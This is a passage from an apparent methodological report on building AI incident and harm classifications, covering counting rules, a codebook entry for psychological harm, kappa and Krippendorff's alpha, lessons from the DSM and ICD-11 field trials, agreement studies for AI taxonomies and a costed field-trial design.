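The third difficulty is harm spread across a society. Paeth and colleagues cite YouTube's recommendation system, which allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say that any one viewer was harmed, though the effect on public debate may have been serious. The editors include such cases but find them the hardest to compare with others. The Dutch scandal belongs here too, because it harmed particular families and was large enough to bring down the government.

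A database's results can depend mostly on what it counts as one incident. Suppose a database holds 200 incidents, 10 of them discrimination, and its editors add a discriminatory benefits scandal that harmed 1,000 families. If they count the scandal as one incident, discrimination makes up 11 of 201 incidents, or about 5%. If they count each family as an incident, it makes up 1,010 of 1,200, or about 84%. Counting the scandal once hides its scale, but if each family is counted, one government programme determines the trend for the whole field.

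A workable rule would count the scandal once and record its size separately:

1. One incident covers harms of a similar kind that come from the same system, the same organisation using it and the same apparent cause.
2. The incident starts with the first known harmful output and ends with the last. Coders may enter "unknown" for either date, and they record later consequences, such as a child's removal, without extending the incident.
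3. Repeats go under the original incident. Coders record the number of events and the number of people harmed, with a range if the sources give only estimates.
4. Harms to a whole society have their own total, which states the population affected and how someone estimated the effect.

Under this rule, the Dutch scandal is one incident with an unknown start and a large number of people harmed. Other rules would also be defensible. An agency that compensates victims could reasonably count families instead, using the same record. The first part of the rule can be hard to apply to a system that changes over the years, because a new version may fail for a new reason. The codebook would then have to say whether an update starts a new incident.

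### A codebook entry for psychological harm

A typical loose definition of psychological harm might read "emotional distress or damage to mental health caused by an AI system". One coder could include a customer who was furious with a chatbot, while another waited for a psychiatric diagnosis. A codebook entry replaces the definition with conditions that both coders can check against the same sources:

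| Part of the entry | Rule |
|---|---|
| Required features | A source describes distress or psychiatric symptoms in at least one particular person, and describes an AI system's output as contributing to them |
| Any one of three | The person sought professional help; missed work, school or caring duties; or gave up ordinary activities or relationships |
| Threshold | The distress lasted at least two weeks, or the person needed emergency psychiatric care sooner |
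| Exclusions | Annoyance or offence alone; distress that a source only predicts; distress from reading about someone else's case |
| Precedence | None: coders also record any death, injury, financial loss or privacy violation |
| Evidence for the harm | "Documented" if it comes from medical records, a court finding or an official inquiry; "reported" if it comes only from the person, relatives, lawyers or journalists |
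| Evidence for the AI's role | "Known" or "potential", with the passage that supports the choice |
| Missing information | "Undetermined" if the sources don't show whether the case meets a condition |

Every case in the category involves distress, because the entry requires it. The three signs listed below it are facts that a news article might mention. The two-week period comes from the DSM's rule for depression and has no special authority here, so a builder should try other periods on real cases. Because of what happened with alcohol abuse, the entry has no precedence rule, so that a disagreement about whether someone also suffered a physical injury does not change the answer about psychological harm.

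The AI's output only has to contribute to the distress, which is easier to establish than CSET's requirement that the harm would not have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues point out that even the company may be unable to determine what would have happened without the AI, since its logs may be incomplete or lost. The lower standard will include some cases in which the AI made little difference, but recording the AI's role as "known" or "potential" lets readers exclude the weaker ones.

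Before writing an entry like this for "manipulation", a builder has to choose between Google DeepMind's definition and the EU AI Act's. A builder who needs both should write separate entries for the tactic and the harm, and let coders apply either or both.

Borderline cases show coders how to read the words that remain vague. Little describes a Latin American trainee who interpreted an English-speaking patient's reserve as the blunted emotion of schizophrenia, while a more senior psychiatrist saw only ordinary self-control. Paeth and colleagues similarly found that repeatedly revising the CSET scheme's definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal backgrounds. The entry should therefore include at least two worked examples, one that qualifies and one that does not.

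Suppose a Dutch mother accused of benefits fraud told a newspaper that she slept badly for months and left her job after officials demanded repayment. A coder might exclude her because people, not software, demanded the money. The entry should include her and state that a harm is still linked to an algorithm when an official acts on the algorithm's output. The harm is "reported", and the AI's role is "potential" unless records show that the algorithm selected her file. Her case adds one to the number of people harmed in the scandal, but it is not a separate incident.

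Suppose an article about the school in Bologna described the sexual deepfakes of students but not how any of the students reacted. The coder would mark psychological harm as "undetermined", though the case would still count as a sexual deepfake. The OECD's monitor lists psychological harm for this case, and the students were probably distressed, but a coder who assumes distress here could assume it for almost any privacy violation, and another coder might not. If a later article reports that a student was too distressed to attend school for three weeks, the coder changes the answer to "yes". This rule undercounts victims whom no journalist has interviewed, so anyone who publishes the total should print the number of undetermined cases beside it.

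## How to measure agreement, and what psychiatry's field trials found

To test a codebook entry, a builder can give two coders the same incidents and compare their answers. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of incidents on which both gave the same answer. But raw agreement makes coders look reliable on any rare category. If two coders each applied "psychological harm" to a random 5% of incidents without reading any of them, they would still agree about 90% of the time, because both would usually say no.

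Kappa, which psychiatrists have used since the 1970s, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each assigned the category at random, at the same rate as they actually used it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The table shows two categories that a pair of coders applied to 100 incidents, with 90% raw agreement on each.

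| | Common category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents each coder put in the category | 50 | 5 |
| Both said yes | 45 | 0 |
| Only one said yes | 10 | 10 |
| Both said no | 45 | 90 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

For the common category, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 (both say yes) plus 0.5 × 0.5 (both say no), or 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. For the rare category, chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 plus 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), about −0.05. Each coder put five incidents in the rare category, with no overlap. A count of incidents in that category would be unreliable, even though it would be accurate to report 90% agreement.

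Kappa also tends to be lower for rare categories, even when the coders are equally careful. This is called the prevalence effect. Suppose each coder gives the right answer on 90% of incidents, whether or not the incident belongs in the category, and the coders' mistakes are independent. They will agree 82% of the time, because both are right on 81% of incidents and both are wrong on 1%. Kappa is 0.64 if half of the incidents belong in the category, but 0.25 if only 5% do.

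A low kappa for a rare category therefore doesn't prove that its definition is worse than the others, but it is a warning that many of the incidents put there may not belong. In this example, each coder would put 140 of 1,000 incidents in the rare category, and only 45 of those 140 would belong there.

Kappa can be easier to interpret when converted into the chance that a second coder would confirm the first one's choice of a category. If coders apply the category to a share P of cases, that chance is kappa + P × (1 − kappa). In the example, P is 14% and kappa is 0.25, so the second coder would confirm only about 36% of the incidents that the first put in the rare category.

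### More than two coders, or more than one label

Basic kappa compares two coders who have both classified every case. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of coders, including when each has classified only some of the cases. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Boberg and colleagues used alpha in their 2026 study of doctors in 19 countries because each doctor read at most two of the nine written cases. If the doctors had chosen at random, but used each diagnosis as often as the group did, two doctors would have disagreed 86.9% of the time. They actually disagreed 45.1% of the time, so alpha was 1 − (0.451 ÷ 0.869), or 0.48. Alpha can also count some disagreements as smaller than others, which is useful for severity ratings because "minor" is closer to "moderate" than to "fatal".

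The measure of agreement needs another adjustment when incidents can have several labels. *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses* (Reed, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient whom one clinician diagnoses with a depressive episode, panic disorder and agoraphobia, while another diagnoses only the depressive episode and agoraphobia. If only identical lists counted as agreement, the clinicians would score zero. The Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap, divides the number of labels they share (two) by the number of different labels they used in total (three), which gives 0.67.

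Overlap has the same weakness as raw agreement, because coders who attach one popular label to every incident will always have overlapping labels. An analyst can correct for this by calculating alpha from overlap. Suppose two coders' labels for the same incident overlap by 0.70 on average, while labels taken from different incidents overlap by 0.40. Observed disagreement is then 0.30 and expected disagreement is 0.60, so alpha is 0.50.

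Reed and colleagues instead treated each diagnosis as a separate yes-or-no question and calculated a kappa for each. In their example, the clinicians agree about depression and agoraphobia but disagree about panic disorder. Separate kappas are more useful to someone revising a codebook, since an average across all labels doesn't show which category needs rewriting.

### One interview or two

Agreement also depends on what information the raters receive. In a joint-rating trial, two clinicians hear the same interview and then diagnose the patient independently. In a test-retest trial, the clinicians interview the patient separately, hours or days apart, so differences in what they learn usually lower agreement.

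*Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women* reports both kinds of agreement for about 100 women. For one disorder, a lack of sexual interest or arousal, raters who listened to a recording of the first interview agreed with the original diagnosis 95% of the time, and kappa was 0.89. When the women had a second interview, with the disorder defined the same way, agreement was 85% and kappa was 0.69.

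Joint rating is therefore better for finding faults in a category's wording, while test-retest is better for showing how far someone can rely on a label in ordinary use.

### The DSM trials

The field trials for the DSM's third edition, published in 1980, seemed to show that explicit criteria had improved agreement. Boberg and colleagues compare the kappas for schizophrenia, which were 0.57 in a 1974 review, 0.58 in a 1977 study, and 0.81 in the DSM-III trials.

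The 0.81 is less certain than it looks. Many diagnoses in those trials had fewer than six patients, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013). The trial researchers therefore calculated kappas for broad groups, such as all anxiety disorders, and gave no margins of error. Grouping raises agreement because two clinicians who disagree about which anxiety disorder a patient has still count as agreeing. The two clinicians also interviewed about a third of the patients together rather than separately.

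The DSM-IV trials mainly examined how new criteria would change the number of people diagnosed. They used selected patients and structured research interviews, so they couldn't show how well ordinary clinicians would agree.

For DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association wanted precise estimates of diagnostic agreement in ordinary clinical practice. The researchers aimed for a standard error below 0.1, or a margin of less than roughly 0.2 either side of each kappa. Rare diagnoses made this difficult. Clarke and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I*, calculated that for a diagnosis found in 5% of patients, a clinic would need a random sample of 560 people to get the 28 cases required, which was more than any clinic could recruit in the time available.

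The field trial researchers used stratified sampling. Each clinic sorted consecutive patients into groups by their existing diagnoses, or by symptoms if the diagnosis was new. A patient who fitted several groups went into the rarest one. The researchers planned for about 50 patients from each group and later weighted the results to match the clinic's real mix of patients. In Houston, 47% of patients qualified for the post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) group, but only 18% of the sample came from it, which left room for rarer conditions. People testing an AI harm classification could similarly oversample incidents that a keyword search links to a rare category, as long as they also sampled other incidents and weighted the results.

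Eleven centres in the United States and Canada took part, with 279 clinicians and 2,246 patients. Over 86% of the patients had a second interview between 4 hours and 2 weeks after the first. The clinicians didn't know the patients' previous diagnoses. They interviewed patients in their usual way, then completed a computer checklist of the criteria.

The trials gave precise enough results for 23 diagnoses, 15 in adults and 8 in children. Five had kappas from 0.60 to 0.79, nine from 0.40 to 0.59, six from 0.20 to 0.39, and three below 0.20. Eight other diagnoses had too few patients for a precise estimate at any site.

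Clinicians agreed well on PTSD, with a pooled kappa of 0.67 from two sites. Major depression had a pooled kappa of 0.28 from four adult sites, and generalised anxiety disorder had 0.20 at the one site that tested it. Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, a proposed new diagnosis, had a pooled kappa of about 0 in adults, so clinicians agreed on it about as often as they would by chance. Alcohol use disorder reached only 0.40, although clinicians using Spitzer's criteria had agreed extremely well on alcoholism, the category it descends from.

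The Houston results show what these numbers could mean for patients. PTSD had a kappa of 0.69 there and a prevalence of 42%, so a second clinician would confirm about 82% of the first clinician's diagnoses. Depression had a kappa of 0.25 and a prevalence of 36%, so a second clinician would confirm about 52% of the first clinician's diagnoses and would diagnose depression in about 27% of the patients whom the first had not.

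The criteria for depression were the same as in DSM-IV, so changes to the wording can't explain its result. Regier and colleagues think overlapping disorders were part of the reason. If one clinician diagnoses a patient with PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, and another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD, they agree on PTSD but disagree on the other three. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, adds that depression's criteria cover too wide a range, from gravely disabled patients to many people who never seek treatment.

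Results also varied greatly between sites. Bipolar I disorder had a kappa of 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 at the University of Texas at San Antonio. The pooled kappa of 0.56 counted as "good" but matched neither site's result. Mild neurocognitive disorder, a modest decline in mental abilities, had a kappa of 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles. Regier and colleagues advise caution with pooled figures when sites differ this much. A builder testing AI categories with several teams should therefore publish each team's result.

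Differences between patients may explain some of the variation. For disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a new childhood diagnosis involving severe outbursts and constant irritability, the site with mostly inpatients had a kappa of 0.49, while two sites with mostly outpatients had 0.06 and 0.11. Clinicians may recognise the disorder more easily when it is severe. Categories of AI harm could similarly look more reliable than they are if people tested them only on notorious, well-documented incidents.

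### The ICD-11 trial

The World Health Organization's trial for the ICD-11 used joint rating, in which one clinician interviewed the patient while another observed and could ask extra questions at the end. Each then independently recorded up to three diagnoses. The trial involved 1,806 patients and 339 clinicians at 28 centres in 13 countries. Reed and colleagues calculated kappas for the 16 diagnoses that clinicians made at least 30 times. These ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a form of long-lasting low mood, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder.

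The ICD-11 guidelines describe the essential features of each disorder, but mostly avoid symptom counts and exact cut-offs. Reed and colleagues say their results challenge the assumption that such guidelines are less reliable than strict criteria. The trial shows that clinicians can agree well without counting symptoms, at least when they hear the same interview. But no comparison group used strict criteria, so we can't tell whether those would have improved agreement.

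The trial took place before publication so that WHO could fix weak guidelines. Panic disorder had a kappa of 0.57, possibly because clinicians struggled to tell unexpected panic attacks from those caused by another disorder, such as a phobia. Reed and colleagues said the final version would explain the distinction in more detail. They also reported revising the description of acute and transient psychotic disorder, which had a kappa of 0.45.

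### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table compares kappas from the three sets of trials. The DSM-III figures are for groups of related disorders.

| Trials | How raters got their information | Schizophrenia | Depression | PTSD | Generalised anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSM-III | Mostly separate interviews | 0.81 | No separate figure | No separate figure | 0.72 (all anxiety disorders) |
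| DSM-5 (adults) | Separate interviews | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| ICD-11 | The same interview | 0.87 | 0.64 (single episode), 0.74 (recurrent) | 0.49 | 0.62 |

Reed and colleagues themselves say that the two trials' figures are not comparable, so the higher agreement in the ICD-11 trial doesn't establish that ICD-11 is more reliable than DSM-5. The clinicians who assessed each patient in the ICD-11 trial heard the same answers, so they had one less reason to disagree.

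The difference in design doesn't explain everything, because PTSD had a lower kappa in the ICD-11 trial than in the DSM-5 trials. One reason may be that the ICD-11 has a narrower definition, which requires the patient to re-experience the trauma as if it were happening now, and clinicians found this hard to apply. Its trial also produced only 51 PTSD diagnoses, so the estimate is less certain. The DSM-5 trials tested PTSD at two sites that served military veterans, where over 40% of patients had it, and such a high prevalence would tend to raise kappa. We can't tell from the numbers alone how much each of these mattered.

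The alpha of 0.48 in the study by Boberg and colleagues is hard to compare with any of these figures. Every doctor read the same written case, which should have made agreement easier. But the doctors had to choose one diagnosis from a list of 30, and nobody told them to work through the ICD-10 criteria systematically.

Alpha also depends heavily on which nine cases the researchers chose. In one case, 94% of doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. In another, written as schizophrenia, 41% diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% schizophrenia. Four of the nine cases were of schizophrenia or a related disorder, and these produced the most disagreement. Inexperience probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement, since agreement didn't differ significantly between psychiatrists and trainees or by years in practice.

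Even studies with similar designs can produce very different results. NovoPsych's *Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews in Behavioural Health*, a blog post by a company that sells psychological assessment tools, summarises a 2026 review by Xie and colleagues of 57 test-retest studies of standardised interviews. The review found a pooled kappa of 0.69. Results for mental disorders varied widely, and no feature that the reviewers tested, including the choice of interview and the time between interviews, explained a significant part of the variation.

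Anyone comparing the reliability of two AI harm classifications should therefore have similar coders apply both to the same incidents, with the same evidence. Comparing kappas from separate studies would not show which classification is more reliable.

### How much agreement is enough

In January 2012, before the DSM-5 results came out, leaders of the project wrote that a kappa above 0.8 would be almost miraculous, 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal, and 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable.

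They argued that psychiatry should not have to meet a higher standard than the rest of medicine. When two doctors separately examined the same patients, kappas were 0.36 to 0.60 for diagnosing anaemia from the inner eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for skin and soft-tissue infections, and 0.07 to 0.26 for findings from pelvic examinations. They also argued that a low kappa can be informative for a rare disorder. With a prevalence of 5% and a kappa of 0.2, a second clinician would diagnose the disorder in 24% of the patients the first had diagnosed with it, and in 4% of the others.

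Robert Spitzer, who had led the work on DSM-III, and several colleagues objected that this lowered the standard. By the usual convention, a kappa below 0.4 was poor. The DSM-III trials had reached an overall kappa of 0.66 with separate interviews, and Spitzer's group took this as evidence that ordinary clinicians could achieve at least 0.6. They also pointed out that the researchers who studied skin infections had called their own result poor, so psychiatrists should not adopt it as a standard.

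The DSM-5 team replied that the DSM-III trials had probably overstated agreement. Clinicians in those trials had chosen which patients to include, and the organisers had trusted them to make their diagnoses independently. Only three diagnostic categories had 25 or more cases, and four perfect kappas were each based on three or fewer cases. The team also said that a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 might be acceptable for rare disorders, where a few random errors can overwhelm the true cases.

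These are good reasons to doubt that 0.66 was a realistic benchmark, but the defence based on rarity doesn't apply to the two results that caused the most trouble, those for depression and generalised anxiety. Between 19% and 37% of patients had depression at the adult sites that tested it, and 20% had generalised anxiety at the site that tested it. When Regier and colleagues published the results, they labelled kappas from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable" rather than acceptable.

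A critic writing in HuffPost called the published results a "deplorable mess" and expected worse agreement outside academic centres. That expectation is plausible. But the critic also described the patients as highly selected, when the trials had recruited from consecutive patients and kept those with several disorders.

*The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* was more positive. It estimated that two-thirds of patients in a general psychiatric practice would get a reliable main diagnosis at the first visit. But it counted alcohol use disorder, which had a kappa of 0.40, as reliable, so the estimate depends on accepting the lower standard.

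The same kappa can get different verbal labels in different studies. A value of 0.5 counted as "good" in the DSM-5 trials but "moderate" in the ICD-11 trial. In the 1970s, Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory. Boberg and colleagues followed Krippendorff's convention for alpha, under which anything below 0.67 is poor. Anyone publishing agreement figures for AI harm categories should give the numbers, the margins of error and the share of cases in each category, because readers can't interpret a word such as "good" without them.

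How much agreement a category needs depends on how it will be used. Suppose each coder puts 5% of incidents in a category and kappa is 0.3. A second coder would then confirm about a third of the first coder's cases. A researcher looking for examples to read could still use the category, since discarding the wrong ones takes only time. But agreement would be too low for a regulator deciding which companies had missed a reporting deadline, because a second coder would reject most of the accusations.

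The builders of a classification should choose the required level of agreement before seeing any results, and leave time to rewrite and retest the categories that miss it. According to Psychiatric Times' *A Response to "How Reliable Is Reliable Enough?"* (2012), the DSM-5 project originally planned for experts to revise criteria that did badly in the first phase of its trials and test them again in a second. But the trials fell at least 18 months behind schedule, and the project's leaders dropped the second phase.

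## What has been measured for AI classifications

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that no formal study has tested whether independent users can apply the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The closest substitute is a test reported in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. Researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, definitions of the Repository's seven broad domains and had it classify the Repository's own entries. It chose the same domain as the Repository's coders 83% of the time. Most of the mismatches were in misinformation, malicious use and AI system safety, which overlap. The result suggests that the definitions convey much of what the coders meant, but it doesn't show that two people would agree. The test also didn't cover the 24 narrower subdomains.

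### Agreement between people

A few researchers have measured human agreement on other AI classifications. Mengesha and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.56 between human raters on one of their monitoring questions and 0.68 on another, so people disagreed fairly often even about carefully worded questions. Disagreement matters most when matches are rare. For the question about chatbots and self-harm, a language model found only two full matches in the AI Incident Database for 2024, so one disputed case would have changed that year's count by half.

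For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, two members of the research team independently coded a random sample of 150 of the study's 1,331 incidents involving children. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure behind it. The coders also flagged incidents where the reports confirmed no harm but a serious one was plausible, and their kappa for those flags was 0.58. The team calculated all three figures before the coders discussed their disagreements. Figures calculated afterward would not show how reliable the codebook is, because the coders would already have settled on one answer.

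The coders found it hardest to separate improper use from malicious use, and breaches of "contextual norms" from non-compliance with rules. A breach of contextual norms means using AI in a setting where it violates expectations about, for example, children's safety. These breaches were the most common failure, with 398 incidents, but that ranking depends partly on a distinction the coders struggled to make. Both they and non-compliance count as deployment failures, so confusing the two doesn't change that group's total of 779 incidents. The finding that deployment failures far outnumber technical failures of the model (196) is therefore more reliable than the ranking of individual failures.

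### What an average can hide

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* has the most detailed results. It uses 32 labels to classify how companies, courts and others respond to AI incidents. Two annotators independently labelled the same 300 records, giving each record up to five labels. Their pooled kappa was 0.76, but they chose identical sets of labels for only 81 records. Kappas for individual labels ranged from 0.17 to 1.00, and five were below 0.6. The table shows five of the 32 labels.

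| Label | Records, annotator 1 | Records, annotator 2 | Records, both | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest protections | 3 | 8 | 1 | 97% | 0.17 |
| Environmental impact management | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Whistleblower reporting and protection | 13 | 11 | 10 | 99% | 0.83 |
| Third-party system access | 23 | 39 | 19 | 92% | 0.57 |
| Court and law enforcement interventions | 55 | 53 | 50 | 97% | 0.91 |

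The annotators had 97% raw agreement on both conflicts of interest and court interventions, but they agreed on the presence of a conflict of interest in only one case. A rare label is more likely to have a low kappa, but rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the environmental and whistleblower labels were also rare and the annotators agreed well on both.

The second annotator also applied labels more often, 1,265 times across all 32 labels compared with 1,083 for the first. Their instructions were to choose every label that clearly applied, and the second annotator seems to have needed less evidence to decide that one did. A rule about how much evidence a label requires might therefore remove more disagreements than rewriting the labels one by one.

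### Who the raters were and what they read

The two annotators saw the names of the labels but not their definitions, so the 0.76 measures how similarly two people interpret the names. With definitions, the annotators might have agreed more, or they might have found distinctions they couldn't apply.

Both annotators also read lists of actions that a language model had extracted from one news article per incident, rather than the articles themselves. When a second language model compared 375 of these extracted statements with the articles, it judged 87% of them faithful. If both annotators read the same mistaken statement, they can agree on the wrong label, which raises kappa. Even if the statement is accurate, a second article about the incident might have led to a different label.

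One record concerns a Norwegian man who ChatGPT falsely said had killed two of his sons. The record is labeled as involving a restriction on an AI system, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news summary tool. Two people who read only "Apple suspended its tool" would probably both apply the label.

Raters who helped build a scheme also know things that its ordinary users don't. Members of the research team coded the child incidents, and *When AI Fails, What's Next?* relied on two of its own authors for validation. These raters may understand what a category is supposed to mean even where its wording is unclear, while a new employee at a regulator has only the codebook.

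In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tested a classification of AI system failures by giving an outside rater, an engineer at Meta, definitions of its six classes and descriptions of 20 incidents. The engineer chose the same class as Bajaj every time, for a kappa of 1.00. But two raters who normally agree on 90% of incidents, for a kappa of about 0.87, would still agree on all 20 about one time in eight. The sample also covered only five of the six classes, with about four incidents per class. Bajaj discloses that the engineer had written a related paper on AI failures, which *Evaluation Blindness* cites, so the two may already have thought about the subject in similar ways.

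### When raters see an answer first

Agreement tends to be higher when people review someone else's label than when they choose their own. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, GPT-4o matched the researchers' labels on 84% of a sample of 50 risks. When the researchers later reviewed the model's labels for the whole catalogue, they found fewer than 1% to be wrong. This may be partly because the categories overlap, so a reviewer can reasonably accept a label they wouldn't have chosen. The low error rate therefore doesn't show how often an independent coder would choose the same label.

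A larger study used categories from OWASP, a community project on software security that publishes a list of the ten most important security risks for applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into the 20 candidate categories for the list or mark them as out of scope. One of them then labelled 1,200 incidents without seeing the models' answers, and disagreed with the models' consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the answers, he or she overruled the consensus on only 553 incidents (46%).

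The reviewer must therefore have switched to the models' answer in at least about 350 cases. The models' answers may have drawn attention to something the reviewer had missed, or they may have swayed the reviewer, as two eminent colleagues seem to have swayed the psychiatrists in the experiment Little described. With only one reviewer, there is no way to tell how much of the change was an improvement.

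The study's headline kappa of 0.20 measures how well security experts' ranking of the risks agrees with a ranking based on the number of incidents, after a correction for the models' errors. It provides little evidence about whether people can apply the categories. Its 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings might agree no better than chance. The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it ranked twelfth in the incident data. Lambros and Wilson suggest that defences stop many of these attacks before they become incidents, in which case both rankings could be reasonable.

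### Language models as raters

A language model can label thousands of incidents at a much lower cost than human coders, and some results suggest that it is about as consistent as a person. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini labelled the records for *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, and it agreed more closely with each of the two annotators (kappas of 0.84 and 0.88) than they did with each other (0.76). This supports using the model for broad counts. But the model had also written the lists of actions that it and the annotators labelled, and its wording may have steered the annotators towards the labels it later chose.

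The overall figures again hide differences between categories. For responses in which a company denied responsibility, the model's kappa was 0.82 with one annotator and 0.48 with the other. In the OWASP study, precision, the share of incidents assigned to a category that belong there, was 93% for prompt injection. It was 13% for "vector and embedding weaknesses", which are flaws in how an application stores and searches the material it gives a model.

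MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in the AI Incident Database. The model rates every incident in 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. MIT based ten of the categories on CSET's framework and added three: psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which broadly means damage to people's ability to know what is true.

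MIT reports that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and plans to publish the details in an article. The comparison is useful only if the experts agree well with each other. If their kappa were 0.4, a model could match them and still be too unreliable for many uses.

In most of the 13 categories, few incidents are likely to cause serious harm, so a rater who always chose "negligible" would often be right. The article would need to give a chance-corrected figure for each category to account for this. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the rating doesn't distinguish a victim who was barely distressed from one whose distress went unreported because no journalist asked about it.

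Running a model several times doesn't solve these problems. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* had GPT-4o classify each risk three times and kept a category only if it appeared at least twice. This filters out random variation, but a model that misunderstands a category can give the same wrong answer three times. Different models can also share a misunderstanding, as when the four models that judged rules for AI agents made the same mistakes.

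### When raters disagree about what is harmful

Automatic systems that check images for harmful content can agree on their labels and still miss a harm. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) generated 2,400 images from descriptions of everyday activities, half written by people who are blind or have low vision and half by people with dwarfism. State-of-the-art detectors, including LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, labelled every image safe. The detectors therefore agreed perfectly, though kappa is undefined when raters use only one label.

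Experts then judged the images using guidelines for each community. They found harmful content in 32% of the images of blind people and 38% of those of people with dwarfism. Some images showed blind people wearing blindfolds as they went about their day, or adults with dwarfism as fantasy characters. The detectors looked for content such as violence and hate, so they could apply their categories correctly and still miss these harms.

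On a sample of 100 images, the experts' agreement on whether an image was harmful (kappa) was 0.65 under the guidelines for blind people and 0.97 under those for people with dwarfism. The experts were researchers with long-standing ties to the communities. Xu and colleagues did not use community members because they wanted to avoid exposing them to offensive images, but two disability organisations helped check and refine the guidelines. The study therefore shows that a different definition of harm changes the result, but not how far members and outsiders would disagree if they used the same definition.

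Such disagreement can easily look like careless coding. Suppose two blind raters find an image demeaning and eight sighted raters do not. A majority vote would record the image as harmless, and an ordinary kappa would count the blind raters' answers as error. Researchers can instead calculate agreement within each group and between the groups. If raters agree within each group but the groups disagree, the groups probably have different standards, and more training would mainly teach one group to adopt the other's. If the blind raters also disagree among themselves, the category's wording may be unclear.

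A codebook can handle different standards by stating whose standard applies or by recording both answers. It also needs examples. When Xu and colleagues gave language models only the written guidelines, the models did worse than random guessing at finding harmful images. They improved substantially with methods such as putting worked examples in the prompt.

### A field trial and its cost

A field trial could avoid most of these weaknesses. Suppose a classification has 12 categories of harm, and coders answer yes, no or undetermined for each one. Eight organisations take part: two incident databases, two regulators, two AI developers and two auditing firms. Each provides three coders who deal with incidents in their normal work and did not help write the categories.

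The trial uses 600 incidents. For each category, the organisers search the incident databases for likely cases and draw 40 at random, for a total of 480. They draw the other 120 from incidents that none of the searches found. The sample should include short, obscure and non-English reports, because coders will face those too. As in the DSM-5 trials, the organisers later weight the results to match the real mix of cases.

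In the first round, two coders independently read the same set of sources for each incident. Half of the pairs work at the same organisation and half at different ones, and comparing the two groups shows whether organisations interpret the categories differently. If a category applies to 8% of the sample and has a kappa of 0.6, the margin of error on that kappa would be about ±0.12, though weighting would widen it.

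The second round tests the rules for finding sources. New pairs of coders search for their own evidence, then classify 150 of the incidents.

Two people from each of two affected communities also classify incidents that concern their own community, so that the organisers can compare their answers with those of the other coders. A language model classifies everything too, but its answers don't count towards a category's result.

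| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 24 coders, 8 hours each | 192 |
| Collecting sources | 600 incidents, 15 minutes each | 150 |
| First round | 600 incidents, 2 coders, 20 minutes each | 400 |
| Second round | 150 incidents, 2 coders, 1 hour each | 300 |
| Community coders | 4 people, each with 8 hours of training and 60 incidents at 20 minutes | 112 |
| Retest | 240 new incidents, 15 minutes to collect sources and 2 coders at 20 minutes | 220 |
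| Coordination and analysis | 1 person for five months | 800 |
| **Total** | | **2,174** |

At $80 an hour including overheads, the trial would cost about $174,000. The times and the hourly rate are guesses, and a pilot with 30 incidents would give better estimates. If classifying an incident took twice as long, the trial would cost about $249,000. The budget includes the retest from the start because the DSM-5 project dropped its retest when the work ran late.

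For every category, the organisers publish how often each coder used it, how often both did, the raw agreement, kappa with its margin of error, and the share of undetermined answers. They also publish each type of organisation's results separately. Before the trial begins, they commit to these rules:

1. If coders used a category in fewer than 20 incidents, it counts as untested. The conflict-of-interest label would fall here, because the two annotators used it in only ten records between them.
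2. A category with a kappa of at least 0.6 stays as it is.
3. The organisers rewrite any category below 0.6 and retest it once on new incidents.
4. If it then scores between 0.4 and 0.6, it stays with a published warning, and nobody should use it to compare companies or decide whether one has missed a legal deadline.
5. If it is still below 0.4, the organisers look at what the second coder chose when only the first used the category. If it was usually one particular neighbour, they merge the two. Otherwise they drop the category from published counts, but coders can still record it as a note so that researchers can find the cases.

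Merging two categories removes disagreement over which of them applies, so the organisers also need to ask users what information they would lose. In the study of child incidents, merging breaches of contextual norms with non-compliance would remove a distinction that the coders found difficult. But a regulator needs to know whether a company broke a rule. The organisers could merge the categories and separately ask whether a court or regulator had found a violation, which coders could answer from a public record.

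## How to revise categories without losing comparability

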